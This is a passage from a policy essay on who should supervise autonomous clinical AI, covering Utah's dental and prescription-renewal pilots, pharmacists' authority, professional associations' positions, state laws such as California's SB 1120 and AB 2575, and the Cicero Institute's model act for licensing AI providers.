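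A hygienist considers every case, so Dentacor's software is not an autonomous agent. It replaces the supervising dentist, whereas Doctronic's agent replaces the prescriber. The hygienist loses the new authority in any case where the software's assessment differs from their own, and will lose it entirely when the agreement ends unless Utah changes the law.

No results from the pilot appear to be public. The Utah Dentistry Licensing Board has six dentists, two hygienists and one public member, according to Utahlexgraph's *Dentist and Dental Hygienist Practice Act*. The board's *Agenda* (2026) scheduled Boyd to discuss the pilot on 4 September, more than a year after the agreement, but does not show whether the members approved.

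Dentists have little income to lose in shelters, where few patients could pay for a private examination. The hygienist and the software serve people whom dentists mostly do not, which Abbott calls client differentiation. A pilot in suburban practices would be a much better test of whether dentists accept the arrangement.

### When two readers make the same mistake

Agreement between a hygienist and an AI is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. If they both misread the same X-rays, they will agree on the wrong answer, and no dentist will see the case.

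*Artificial Intelligence and the Evolving Standard of Care in Dentistry* (Perry, Zoukhri and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled sensitivity of 94% for AI that detects decay between teeth on bitewing X-rays, which show the crowns of the back teeth. Suppose Dentacor's software has the same sensitivity on 1,000 teeth, 200 of them decayed, and the hygienist finds 80% of the decayed teeth. Suppose also that each wrongly reports decay in 10% of the healthy teeth. The table shows the results if their errors are unrelated and if they overlap as much as possible.

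| Result for 1,000 teeth | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a dentist | 191 | 28 |
| Decayed, but both readers miss it | 2 | 12 |
| Healthy, but both readers report decay | 8 | 80 |

If their errors are unrelated, the software misses 12 of the 200 decayed teeth (6%) and the hygienist misses 20% of those 12, so both miss only about two. If their errors overlap completely, the hygienist also misses all 12.

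The pilot would also look more successful if the readers' errors overlapped, because they would agree on 97% of the teeth instead of 81% and the dentist would have far less to do. A high agreement rate could mean that both readers are accurate or that they make the same errors.

The hygienist and the software will probably make some of the same mistakes, because both read the same X-ray. If its angle makes neighbouring teeth overlap, the decay between them may be invisible to anyone. If the software learned from X-rays that clinicians labelled, it could also repeat their habits. Automation bias can sway a hygienist who sees the software's answer first. But a hygienist can also look in the patient's mouth and ask where it hurts, which the software cannot do.

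Dentacor could reduce the overlap by having the hygienist record a diagnosis before seeing the software's. A dentist could then measure the remaining overlap by checking a random sample of the cases in which the two agreed, including those they both called healthy. The same check would show how much each reader contributes. If hygienists were accurate without the software, the state would have a reason to let them diagnose without it. The company might question whether it needs a hygienist to read the X-ray if hygienists hardly ever corrected the software.

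### What pharmacists may do without a prescriber

Pharmacists already have some authority to keep a patient on a medicine. Most states let them give an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine for a long-term condition when they have tried and failed to reach the prescriber, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Arizona and Oklahoma allow such refills only in a declared emergency.

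In Utah, a pharmacist or even a pharmacy intern can provide an emergency refill of a medicine that the patient is currently using and the pharmacy has on file. The refill can be for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. If the woman who takes lisinopril last collected a 90-day supply, she could apparently get another 90 days this way, which is the most Doctronic's agent may approve at once. But an emergency refill only covers a gap in her supply, while the agent issues a new prescription that she can take to any pharmacy in the state.

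Nearly every state permits some form of collaborative agreement, which may let pharmacists start, change or continue certain medicines. A few states also let pharmacists prescribe some medicines on their own authority. Idaho, for example, allows this for minor conditions and for some conditions that do not need a new diagnosis. In April 2026, Utah was writing new rules on prescribing by pharmacists, according to David Nau, a pharmacy professor interviewed in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026).

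### The complaint about the renewal pilot

Nau thought pharmacists should have at least as much authority to renew prescriptions as an AI that knows less about the patient. Nau pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, which Doctronic's agent cannot do.

Sandy Shtab, who handles government affairs for the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems, made a similar complaint in the company's *Expert Q&A* (2026). Shtab said that pharmacists had spent years unsuccessfully asking legislatures for authority to do similar work under clinicians' leadership, and that the pilot had let AI "leapfrog" them. Taken literally, this leaves out the collaborative agreements that many pharmacists already have. It more fairly describes Doctronic's permission to renew a prescription without any agreement with the clinician who first wrote it.

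Shtab's colleague Silvia Sacalis, a pharmacist, compared the pilot to a collaborative agreement, since the agent also works within limits that someone else has set. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board also include "collaborative practice" among possible long-term models for regulating clinical AI, with a physician as the collaborator. That arrangement would give software a relationship with physicians much like the one pharmacists have had to negotiate.

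The state has used pharmacists' existing powers to defend the pilot. In its May memorandum, the AI office argued that pharmacists may already continue a treatment based on the dispensing history, so requiring Doctronic to obtain full medical records would hold the AI to a higher standard. But this argument supports pharmacists at least as well as it supports the agent. The comparison helps Doctronic only if a dispensing history is enough to renew lisinopril safely, and in that case a pharmacist with the same history and a blood pressure cuff should be able to renew it too.

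The office conceded that the comparison was incomplete. An emergency refill is also an exception for people who are about to run out of medication, so it is a weak precedent for a service that anyone can choose as the normal way to renew a prescription.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy could not have given pharmacists the same power, because its agreements cover only AI products. The office explains that only the legislature or the responsible agency can change a rule for everyone. A company can therefore negotiate a contract for its software, while pharmacists have to campaign for a rule change. This gives software a faster route to new clinical authority than any human profession has, regardless of which is safer.

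Dentacor's hygienists benefited from that route because their employer brought an AI product to the office. A pharmacy could try the same thing by proposing that a pharmacist and an agent renew prescriptions when they agree, and that a physician decide the rest. The pharmacist's and the agent's errors might overlap less than those of two readers of one X-ray, because the pharmacist could collect separate evidence, such as a blood pressure reading.

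Hygienists and pharmacists thus fared differently in large part because of who applied. Dentacor runs a hygiene service and wanted its hygienists to do more, whereas Doctronic has its own physicians and had no obvious reason to design a role for pharmacists who work for someone else. The state could correct for this by asking every applicant which licensed professions could do each supervisory task, instead of considering only the one the company already employs.

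### Pharmacists as supervisors of renewal agents

Pharmacists have a strong claim to check an agent's renewals, even in states that do not let them prescribe. Spotting drug interactions, duplicate medicines and wrong doses is central to their training. According to the memorandum, they often find discrepancies in the medicines of patients who have moved between a hospital, an emergency department and a primary care office.

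Pharmacists also have a legal duty to look for such problems. A 1990 federal law requires states to ensure that pharmacists do so before dispensing prescriptions to Medicaid patients, and most states have extended the requirement to other patients. Reviewing a renewal from Doctronic would therefore fit pharmacists' existing role, but they lack the power to settle any doubts they have about it. In Utah's refill pilots, they can raise those doubts with a physician at the company that issued the renewal, so the company makes the final decision on whether to stand by it.

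The pharmacist can still refuse to dispense, or can call the original prescriber with questions. Doctronic and the other companies in the pilots collect the prescriber's details and can pass them to a pharmacist who asks. The prescriber gets no alert about the renewal, so a call from the pharmacist may be the only way someone who knows the patient hears of it in time.

Much of the evidence on pharmacists concerns their ability to manage treatment, not to supervise software. In a Canadian trial published in 2015, Ross Tsuyuki and colleagues randomly assigned some of 248 people with poorly controlled blood pressure to a pharmacist who could prescribe. After six months, their systolic pressure had fallen by 6.6 mmHg more than that of patients who received usual care and written information. These pharmacists saw their patients repeatedly and could order laboratory tests. The trial is therefore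 good evidence that pharmacists can take responsibility for a drug like lisinopril, but much weaker evidence that a pharmacist at a busy counter would notice when an AI agent wrongly renewed a prescription.

#### Missing records

A community pharmacist usually works from patient records with much the same gaps as those Doctronic's agent uses. The memorandum gives examples of what either could miss. A patient on an antidepressant may since have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, in which some antidepressants can trigger mania. Another may have become pregnant while taking a drug that can harm the fetus.

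These gaps are a serious objection to letting a pharmacist alone approve every renewal, but a poor reason to prefer Doctronic's physicians, who also depend largely on what the agent has collected. Access to the patient's record may matter more than the reviewer's profession. A pharmacist employed by the patient's clinic could see the kidney test that the Doctronic physician and the retail pharmacist would miss.

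#### Time

Suppose a pharmacist checks 300 prescriptions in a ten-hour day, or one every two minutes. If 40 of them come from an agent and take five minutes each, the pharmacist needs another two hours. The agent might save some of that time by reducing the staff's calls to clinics about expired prescriptions, which *Drug Topics* describes as a heavy burden. Nau doubted the saving would be large, since many patients only learn they have no refills left when they reach the pharmacy, and the staff may still call the clinic for them.

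The AI office says it designs its pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible. This spares pharmacists extra duties, but the pilots still rely on the ordinary check at the counter as a safeguard, without adding time for it. A state that wanted pharmacists to supervise the agent would have to pay for their time and limit how many renewals each one reviewed.

#### Who profits from a renewal

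A pharmacist who works for a chain is independent of the AI company, but the chain earns money when it dispenses a medicine and usually earns nothing when its pharmacist refuses. Doctronic also benefits from approving renewals smoothly. Doctronic's physician and the pharmacist are therefore separate checks, but both their employers gain when a renewal is approved.

Pharmacists already face this conflict of interest with prescriptions written by people, and they still question many of them. Their professional duty and the threat of losing their licence give them reason to. The conflict would matter more if the pharmacist's approval were the only human check on a renewal, particularly if the pharmacy had a contract with the AI company to receive its prescriptions.

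A pharmacist who does not dispense the medicine would be a better auditor, with the necessary expertise but no financial interest in the sale. The state could pay pharmacists at a university or a health system to examine a random sample of renewals, with access to the patients' clinic records. The pharmacist at the counter would still check each prescription, and could also be given the power to hold a renewal until the patient's clinic, not the AI company, had answered a specific question about it.

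Pharmacists do not all want the same role. Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist on *Drug Topics*' editorial advisory board, thought it unwise to let AI authorise renewals at all, especially for mental health medicines, because a sudden event in a patient's life can change what treatment they need. Nilesh Desai, chief pharmacy officer at the University of Miami's medical school, said in Pharmacy Times' *AI Prescription Refills Spark Debate Over Safety* (2026) that AI could gather information and flag exceptions, but that "qualified health care professionals" should oversee the decision to continue, change or stop a medicine. Desai's wording could include pharmacists and nurse practitioners as well as physicians.

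## Whom professional associations and state laws name as overseer

Desai's phrase, "qualified health care professionals", would allow several professions to oversee clinical AI. The AMA uses a similar phrase, "qualified human", but defines it to include only physicians. Other associations mostly claim the role for their own members or ask that their members be included. State laws that require a human reviewer tend to let more than one profession do the review.

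### The AMA's "qualified human"

AMA policy H-480.931 covers any clinical decision that AI influences. It calls for specified points at which a qualified human can intervene and, with few exceptions, for someone who can override the software. The policy text that Tyroch (2026) reprints in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* requires this person to be a licensed physician with the training to "independently provide the same medical service without the aid of AI".

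Requiring overseers to be able to do the work unaided is sensible, because someone who cannot do a task is unlikely to notice when software does it badly. Few professional bodies ask this much of their own members, and the requirement rules out many physicians. A dermatologist may legally manage heart failure but would not qualify to oversee an AI that does so, and a family doctor who rarely reads retinal photographs would not qualify to oversee IDx-DR.

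The requirement to be a physician is harder to defend because it excludes people who lawfully provide the same service. A nurse practitioner in Utah can renew lisinopril on her own authority, and a nurse anaesthetist in many states can give propofol with no anaesthesiologist involved. An optometrist can diagnose diabetic retinopathy. Under this requirement, none of them could be the qualified human overseeing software that does the same work, though each may be fully able to do it without AI.

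The AMA's best argument is that physicians' broader training helps them notice problems outside the task. For example, a patient who requests more lisinopril might have breathlessness that suggests heart failure. Chan and Chen's results from emergency departments give this argument some support, but the policy also covers routine primary care, where most studies have found little difference between the professions. A state could keep the competence requirement, open supervision to every profession that may lawfully provide the service, and add a physician only for tasks in which one has been shown to help. Another clause of the AMA policy is less strict, allowing patients to request a review of an AI-influenced decision by a "licensed clinician".

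Even the competence requirement will not work for every product. Some software uses an ordinary electrocardiogram to estimate how strongly the heart is pumping. Cardiologists cannot reliably do this by eye, but they can check the estimate with an ultrasound scan. If software predicts a disease years before any other test can find it, however, no physician can provide the same service unaided, so nobody would qualify to supervise it.

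The policy calls for physicians to apply their judgement earlier in a patient's care as the potential for harm rises, and for medical specialty societies and other experts to set the standards for AI in their own fields. Physicians would then both write the rules and review the decisions, which combines what Abbott calls intellectual jurisdiction and subordination.

### What the AMA adopted in June 2026

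In June 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, considered three resolutions on autonomous AI. One came from Roxanne Tyroch, a physician in the association's private practice section, who cited the Doctronic pilot and a model bill for licensing AI. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the Texas Medical Association had already adopted a position against AI as an independent prescriber and asked its delegates to take the issue to the AMA.

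The AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026) sets out each proposal and what became of it.

| Text | Main request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 238 | Laws against using AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing, or as a substitute for a physician in managing care | Replaced |
| Resolution 246 (Tyroch's) | Model bills to stop AI from substituting for physicians, and to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI | Replaced |
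| Resolution 249 | Licensing of autonomous clinical AI by "an appropriate body", with direct physician supervision | Replaced |
| Committee's alternative | The ban from Resolution 238, plus a study of licensing | Delegates rewrote it without the ban |
| Final directive | Five requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous AI, plus a study of licensing | Adopted |

The AMA therefore adopted neither a ban on independent AI nor a policy against licensing it, although the final text kept the title "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence". Physicians also disagreed about whether AI should be licensed. Tyroch wanted to block licences, while the sponsors of Resolution 249 wanted an official body to issue them. It was also odd for Tyroch's proposal to target the federation, because states issue medical licences and the federation only advises their boards.

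Under the directive, the AMA will lobby for laws that require autonomous AI to do the following, as Henry (2026) lists them in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*:

- work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician
- respect continuity of care
- have auditable data showing that it is safe and effective
- follow the relevant regulations, including those on liability and documentation
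- comply with the AMA's existing policy on AI

Most of this could apply to any overseer. Only the requirement for a treating physician specifies a profession, and it could exclude many patients. If the woman who takes lisinopril gets all her care from a nurse practitioner who runs her own clinic, she has no treating physician, so nobody could direct the agent for her. The same is true of people with no regular clinician, whom Utah's AI office particularly wanted to reach. A company could answer that its own physician becomes the treating physician by approving a renewal, but then the requirement would do little for continuity of care.

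The directive also does not specify what "direction" involves. A physician might approve every renewal, or write a protocol once and never look at a case. Many nurse practitioners' collaborative agreements are vague in much the same way.

At the same meeting, delegates renewed a policy against letting advanced practice nurses in the Department of Veterans Affairs work outside physician-led teams. The AMA now wants software to work under physicians, an arrangement that 27 states no longer require for nurse practitioners. The licensing study that delegates ordered will cover the possible effect of licensing "on the profession" as well as on the relationship between physicians and patients, so the AMA is fairly open about its own interest.

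### Authority for physicians, liability for developers

Other AMA policies cover liability when AI harms a patient. They state that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it and insure against it. An employer or insurer that requires clinicians to use a system, and so prevents them from reducing the risk, should bear all the liability. Physicians should not be liable for a tool's performance unless they knew, or had reason to know, of concerns about its quality or safety.

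The argument for this position is that whoever controls the software should be liable for it. The developer can retrain the software, but a clinician who sees only the result cannot. The maker of IDx-DR already accepts liability by contract.

But the AMA also wants physicians to direct autonomous AI and be able to override it. That is control too, so by the AMA's own principle physicians should bear some liability. Otherwise they would be paid to catch errors without being liable for the ones they missed.

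The two positions are easier to reconcile if the agent's mistake and the reviewer's mistake are treated separately. Suppose the agent renews lisinopril although the woman's record shows failing kidneys, and a physician approves the renewal without opening the record. The developer should be responsible for the agent's error, but the AMA's policies are unclear about who should be responsible for the physician's failure to check the record.

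Even a small share of the liability would give the reviewer a reason to check. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 contains an error that would do $200,000 of harm, and a careful five-minute review catches half of these errors. The review prevents an average of $100 of harm per renewal. If the physician's time costs $15, the physician does better by checking only if they bear more than 15% of the harm. The developer could bear the other 85%, which would give it a strong reason to fix the agent. Malpractice insurance would weaken the physician's incentive, so the risk of losing a licence might matter more than the risk of paying damages.

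### The Federation of State Medical Boards

Medical boards control that risk in most states. Their association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), adopted guidance on AI in April 2024. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* states that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm that results.

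The guidance is more specific than the AMA's directive about what a physician must do. Physicians should be ready to explain why they followed an AI's recommendation, and should document their reason if they depart from it. Following a recommendation without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If nobody can trace how the software reached its answer, the physician should still be able to offer a reasonable interpretation and explain why acting on the answer, or ignoring it, met the standard of care. Board scrutiny should increase as the software's work comes closer to practising medicine.

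This could coexist with the AMA's seemingly opposite view on liability, because medical boards discipline physicians while courts award damages. A state could make the developer pay for an agent's error and still let the board punish a physician who approved the renewal without reading it. The two positions conflict when a careful physician could not have prevented the harm, because the AMA would excuse the physician and the federation's wording, read literally, would not.

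The federation's approach depends on a physician using the tool. Medical boards "do not regulate tools or technologies", according to the guidance, so if an agent renews a prescription by itself, the board may have nobody to discipline. Utah's agreement with Doctronic adds to this problem by protecting the named prescriber. The federation anticipated part of the problem in 2024, when it advised boards to examine how their states define the practice of medicine so they could keep overseeing anyone who provides care, "human or otherwise". It also warned them against regulating anything outside their authority.

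In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) set up a workgroup on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. According to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), the group will draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards, including on "practitioner qualifications and oversight responsibilities". "Practitioner" is broader than "physician", but one word in a press release is weak evidence of what FSMB intends. In September, FSMB's *Public Policy Compendium* still listed the 2024 guidance as its AI policy.

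### Nurses, nurse practitioners and physician assistants

The American Nurses Association (ANA) makes much the same claim for nurses as the AMA does for physicians. ANA's *Artificial intelligence is changing nursing* says nurses must remain "the accountable decision-makers for patient care". In April 2026 it brought together nursing leaders from practice, research, regulation and industry. They wanted "nurse-led guardrails" and listed unclear liability among the main risks, according to ANA's *American Nurses Association Calls for Nurse-Led Guardrails on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026).

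Nurses and physicians could each be right about their own decisions. If hospital software suggests how often to turn a patient to prevent bedsores, a nurse normally decides whether to follow the suggestion and often knows more about this than the physician does. The AMA's policy makes no exception for nursing decisions, so read literally, it would require the qualified human to be a physician here too.

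The bodies that represent other prescribers mostly ask for neutral wording. AANP, which represents nurse practitioners, says in its position statement *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the judgement of "the health care provider" should be the defining factor in diagnosis and treatment. The word "provider" is itself disputed. A resolution before the AMA in June was titled "Physicians are not Providers", and the reviewing committee recommended adopting an amended version.

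Some of the argument about wording concerns payment. The nurse anaesthetists' association, AANA (2026), asked federal health officials to ensure that new billing codes for AI services use "provider neutral language", arguing that this would improve access and give Medicare more accurate figures on who provides the services. *AAPA Urges HHS to Include PAs in Future Reimbursement Rules* (Simon, 2026) describes a similar request from the physician assistants' association, which wanted any new rules to let its members use AI and be paid for it. If a billing code or supervision rule names only physicians, other clinicians may not be paid for work that state law lets them do.

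In its letter, the nurse anaesthetists' association also insisted that AI should never replace its members' judgement. It cited Sedasys as a warning, claiming the machine failed commercially because it could not adapt to the complexity of real patients. That is partly fair, but the association left out the costly requirement to keep an anaesthesia professional on site, a role nurse anaesthetists could fill.

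None of these nursing and physician assistant statements includes a competence test as clear as the AMA's. The term "health care provider" could cover a nurse practitioner who has spent her career in paediatrics and now oversees an agent that adjusts heart drugs for elderly patients. Neutral wording avoids favouring one profession, but a state would still have to specify what the reviewer must be able to do.

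### Unions and the right to override

Nurses' unions have concentrated on protecting workers who disagree with the software. In California they backed AB 2575, a bill that would let anyone providing direct patient care override an AI tool when their judgement, within their scope of practice, calls for it. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the bill would also bar employers from retaliating and let workers who suffered retaliation complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. The legislature passed the bill in 2026, and the governor had until 30 September to sign or veto it, according to National Nurses United (2026).

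AB 2575 also deals with liability. Suppose a hospital's software wrongly rates a patient as low risk, a nurse accepts the rating, and the patient deteriorates. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill would bar the developer and the hospital from arguing in court that the nurse's failure to override the software broke the link between their product and the harm. The bill's supporters go further in a statement that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) quotes. They argue that workers who use their professional judgement should not be liable for AI errors, whether they follow the software or override it.

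This resembles the AMA's position on liability, but it is easier to defend for a nurse whose employer makes her use the tool, because she did not choose it and may have only seconds to judge each result. A physician who seeks the authority to direct an AI has more control over it, and so has a weaker case for being free of responsibility.

A right to override a decision works only if a worker sees the decision in time. Workers on a hospital ward normally do, but in the later phases of Utah's renewal pilot, the pharmacist may be the only one who does.

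The unions also say openly that they want to protect jobs. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said AB 2575 would ensure that AI tools "do not replace our jobs". The AFT, a teachers' union that also represents nurses and physicians, opposes proposals to license AI as a clinician. In AFT's *Healthcare workers warn*, Michael Massey, a resident physician in Maryland, objected that nobody seemed to be accountable if an autonomous system made a mistake. Workers who may lose their jobs have an interest in making this argument, but a patient injured by such a system would also want to know who was accountable.

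### Laws on insurers' decisions

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case, may deny, delay or change care on those grounds. The reviewer must consider the requesting clinician's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

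SB 1120 does not require the reviewer to be a physician, although the California Medical Association sponsored it and supporters called it the Physicians Make Decisions Act. California already applied the same standard to people who reviewed claims at insurance companies, and SB 1120 extended it to decisions that involve software. The resulting standard is close to the AMA's definition of a qualified human, including its competence requirement, but is not limited to physicians.

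Texas passed a similar law, SB 815, in 2025 with the support of the state's medical association. According to Pierce, it bars insurers from using AI to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly" and requires an appropriately trained and qualified person to make the decision. The state's insurance department can audit how insurers use the software.

Physicians have a financial interest in these laws, because they often go unpaid when an insurer refuses to cover treatment. But patients usually want the treatment too, so physicians' and patients' interests conflict less here than they do over prescription renewals. In June 2026, the AMA adopted a policy against substituting autonomous AI for physician review in coverage decisions. That policy is narrower than the California law the AMA's state affiliate had sponsored.

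SB 1120 would be a poor model for prescribing rules if a state copied it too closely. It lets software approve treatment but requires a person to make refusals, because an insurer does the most harm by denying care that a patient needs. An agent that renews prescriptions can do more direct harm by approving a drug that has become dangerous, so a rule for that agent would need to require human review of its approvals, or at least a sample of them.

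### Illinois's law on AI therapy

Illinois took a stricter approach in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. It bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professionals it names include:

- clinical psychologists
- social workers
- professional counsellors
- marriage and family therapists
- some addiction counsellors
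- music therapists
- advanced practice psychiatric nurses

The definition also covers anyone else the state authorises to provide therapy, except physicians. A psychiatrist, who would be the obvious overseer under the AMA's policy, is therefore not a "licensed professional" under this law. Physicians are probably excluded more because other Illinois statutes govern what they may do than because of any doubt about psychiatrists' competence.

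A therapist may use AI for administrative work and for some support, such as preparing notes, but must take full responsibility for its output. Clients must give written consent if the AI uses a recording or transcript of their session. AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or detect their emotions or mental states. It may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

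The law therefore names many professions as reviewers but gives none of them the power to authorise an autonomous agent. A psychologist could not let a therapy chatbot treat clients even if she had tested it thoroughly and planned to read every conversation afterwards. The ban applies equally to programs that treat mild anxiety and programs that treat suicidal people. Legislators may have preferred a ban that is simple to enforce, since a conversation about mild anxiety can turn into one about suicide. The ban also protects therapists from a cheap competitor, and the law has no provision for loosening it as evidence builds up.

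### Bills on clinical decisions

California legislators have also considered a general rule for clinics and hospitals. As amended in April 2026, AB 1979 would prevent clinical decisions from being based solely on the output of decision-support software, according to an analysis for the California Assembly (2026). A licensed health care professional would have to review and approve each decision using independent judgement. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and a coalition that included physicians' associations opposed an earlier version, according to another California Assembly analysis. The requirement would apply in physicians' own offices, which may help explain their associations' opposition.

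| Law or bill | Who may act as reviewer | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | Makes any decision to deny, delay or change care as medically unnecessary |
| Texas SB 815 | An appropriately trained and qualified person | Makes any adverse decision on coverage |
| Illinois therapy law | Licensed therapists of several kinds, but not physicians | Conducts the therapy and approves any plan that AI drafts |
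| California AB 1979 (bill) | Any licensed health care professional | Uses independent judgement before approving a decision based on software |
| California AB 2575 (bill) | Any worker providing direct care, within their scope of practice | May override the software |

"Independent judgement" is difficult to enforce because the record looks the same whether a nurse who approves 200 recommendations in an hour used her judgement on all of them or on none. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804*, a bill that covers nurses' use of AI, takes a more practical approach. Employers would have to train nurses in the software's known failures, let them see the data and main factors behind each recommendation, and keep records of their validation and bias checks. A nurse who broke the bill's rules on AI could face professional discipline, but she would have the information she needed to check the software's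 work.

### Laws that reserve the title "nurse"

Some states regulate the professional titles software may use. Oregon's law, passed in 2025, covers titles from nurse practitioner to nursing assistant. Nurses in Washington testified for a similar bill, HB 2155, arguing that it would preserve trust in nursing and protect patients, according to WSNA's *Sorry, AI, you can't call yourself a nurse*. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, covers all the licensed health professions. It forbids companies to use titles, letters or phrases that suggest a licensed person is providing care when the patient is dealing with AI.

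Title laws address the problem Akerlof described, in which buyers cannot judge quality for themselves. A patient who reads "nurse" reasonably assumes it refers to someone who has trained, passed an exam and can lose a licence. If software could use the title, patients could infer less from it, even about human nurses. The laws also benefit the profession, but they place little burden on everyone else, because a company can still sell the same product under an accurate name.

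California's law also lets a licensing board act against a company whose AI implies that it is licensed, even though the company holds no licence. In its 2024 guidance, the federation assumed that boards lacked this power. But these laws don't appoint a reviewer or require anyone to check the software's decisions. A company could comply by renaming its "AI nurse" a "care assistant", without changing how the software works or who supervises it.

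## Proposals to license the AI itself

Laws that protect professional titles don't settle who checks the software's work. Some legislators want states to issue a new kind of licence to the company behind an AI agent. A new regulator, rather than an existing profession, would oversee these companies. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law by the end of July. Bills to license AI in Idaho and Iowa failed, but their sponsors have since revised the model text and are likely to try again.

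### The Cicero Institute's model act

Both bills came from the Cicero Institute, a conservative policy group that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale started. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the institute posted version 2.1 of its model act on 25 September. The main provisions match those of version 2.0, which the institute published on 17 August as *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026).

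The act creates a type of health care provider called an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". A company holds the licence. If a patient reasonably relies on the company's service, the company has a provider–patient relationship with them and owes them a duty of care. It must also put the patient's interests before its own. For example, it could not set its agent to favour an affiliated pharmacy unless that pharmacy was cheaper or otherwise better for the patient.

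Calling the company a provider is also an attempt to keep its software under state law. A Class A licence covers services that do not rely on FDA clearance, Class B covers cleared products, and Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring that involve no diagnosis. The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* says startups could deploy highly autonomous products without waiting years for the FDA. But a state cannot exempt a product from the federal definition of a medical device, and the act does not authorise anything that federal law expressly prohibits, so a company with a valid Class A licence could still be selling an illegal device.

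### Who supervises at each level

Under the act, whether a service needs a licence depends on the combination of the AI's autonomy and the seriousness of the patient's condition. L1, L2 and L3 are levels of licence.

| Patient's condition | AI gives information | AI suggests options | AI acts under supervision | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, or L2 if it orders drugs, tests or devices | L3 |
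| Chronic or non-critical | Exempt | Exempt | L2 | L3 |
| Critical or time-sensitive | Exempt | L1, if people rely on it in place of their own judgement | L2 | L3 |

Software that only suggested a lisinopril renewal to a clinic would need no licence, because high blood pressure is a chronic condition. An agent that issued the renewal under supervision would need an L2 licence, and one that issued it alone would need an L3. Agents at either level could prescribe any drug except controlled substances.

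An L2 agent works under "a licensed human provider who retains intervening ability". The act does not specify the provider's profession, so a nurse practitioner could supervise the lisinopril renewals. A pharmacist might also be able to, though the act does not let anyone exceed the scope of their licence. This is more open than the AMA's policy but much vaguer than Utah's contracts. The act does not limit how many agents a provider can supervise or set a minimum number of cases to review, so a provider who could stop a renewal but never looked at one might satisfy the definition.

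At L3, no human routinely checks individual cases, but every company with an L2 or L3 licence must appoint a physician as medical director to oversee the agent's scope, safety rules, escalation and quality. The act therefore reserves a job for physicians, even though it includes a promise not to protect "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". The job comes with few conditions. A dermatologist with shares in the company could direct an agent that adjusts heart drugs, and the appointment alone would not make the dermatologist liable for the agent's mistakes.

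In its summary for legislators, also called *The AI Clinical Services Act*, the Cicero Institute overstates how well combining autonomy with severity keeps oversight proportionate to risk. A fully autonomous agent needs the same L3 licence whether it orders routine screening tests or treats strokes. The regulator could set stricter standards for the stroke agent, but the licence levels do not require it.

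### Two years on a provisional licence

A new company normally spends at least two years in a "sandbox", a trial period in which the state can limit what the company's agent does. The state may restrict the agent to certain counties or diseases, cap the number of patients, or require physicians to confirm a set number of decisions. To get a full licence, the company must show that its agent performs at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human provider in the same field. It can apply early if its results are good enough.

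"Reasonably prudent" is a phrase from negligence law, and the act does not specify what error rate would meet that standard. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, asked at a *Newsweek* event whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis, and said nobody knew. *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Anderson considers the lack of proof that these tools work a bigger obstacle than policy.

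When evidence is thin, the burden of proof matters a lot. Suppose prudent clinicians approve a dangerous renewal once in 1,000 cases. To show with 95% confidence that its agent is no worse, a company would need about 3,000 audited renewals without a single dangerous one. An agent exactly as safe as the clinicians would pass that test only 5% of the time, and one three times as safe would pass 37% of the time. But if the state had to show that the agent was worse, a bad agent could easily go undetected. An agent twice as dangerous as the clinicians would have a 41% chance of making no more than one dangerous error in 1,000 audited renewals.

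The act puts the burden on a company applying for a full licence. But it presumes that AI services are allowed unless the state identifies a specific risk, and requires substantial evidence for a denial or a new restriction.

The state has 30 days to check that an application is complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the project needs a full research ethics review. If it misses the deadline, the company can swear that it meets the requirements and receive a provisional licence for up to 90 days. This could expose patients to an unexamined agent because an office was short of staff. A deadline is a sensible protection against officials who delay, but refunding the application fee would also penalise delay, without putting patients at risk.

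Patients could use the agent despite the sandbox's limits on location and numbers if they consented and a physician attested that they met one of six criteria, such as living in an area short of clinicians or having several chronic conditions. These patients may have the most to gain from easier access, but they are also among the most likely to be hurt by an error, and a cap on an untested agent is meant to limit that harm.

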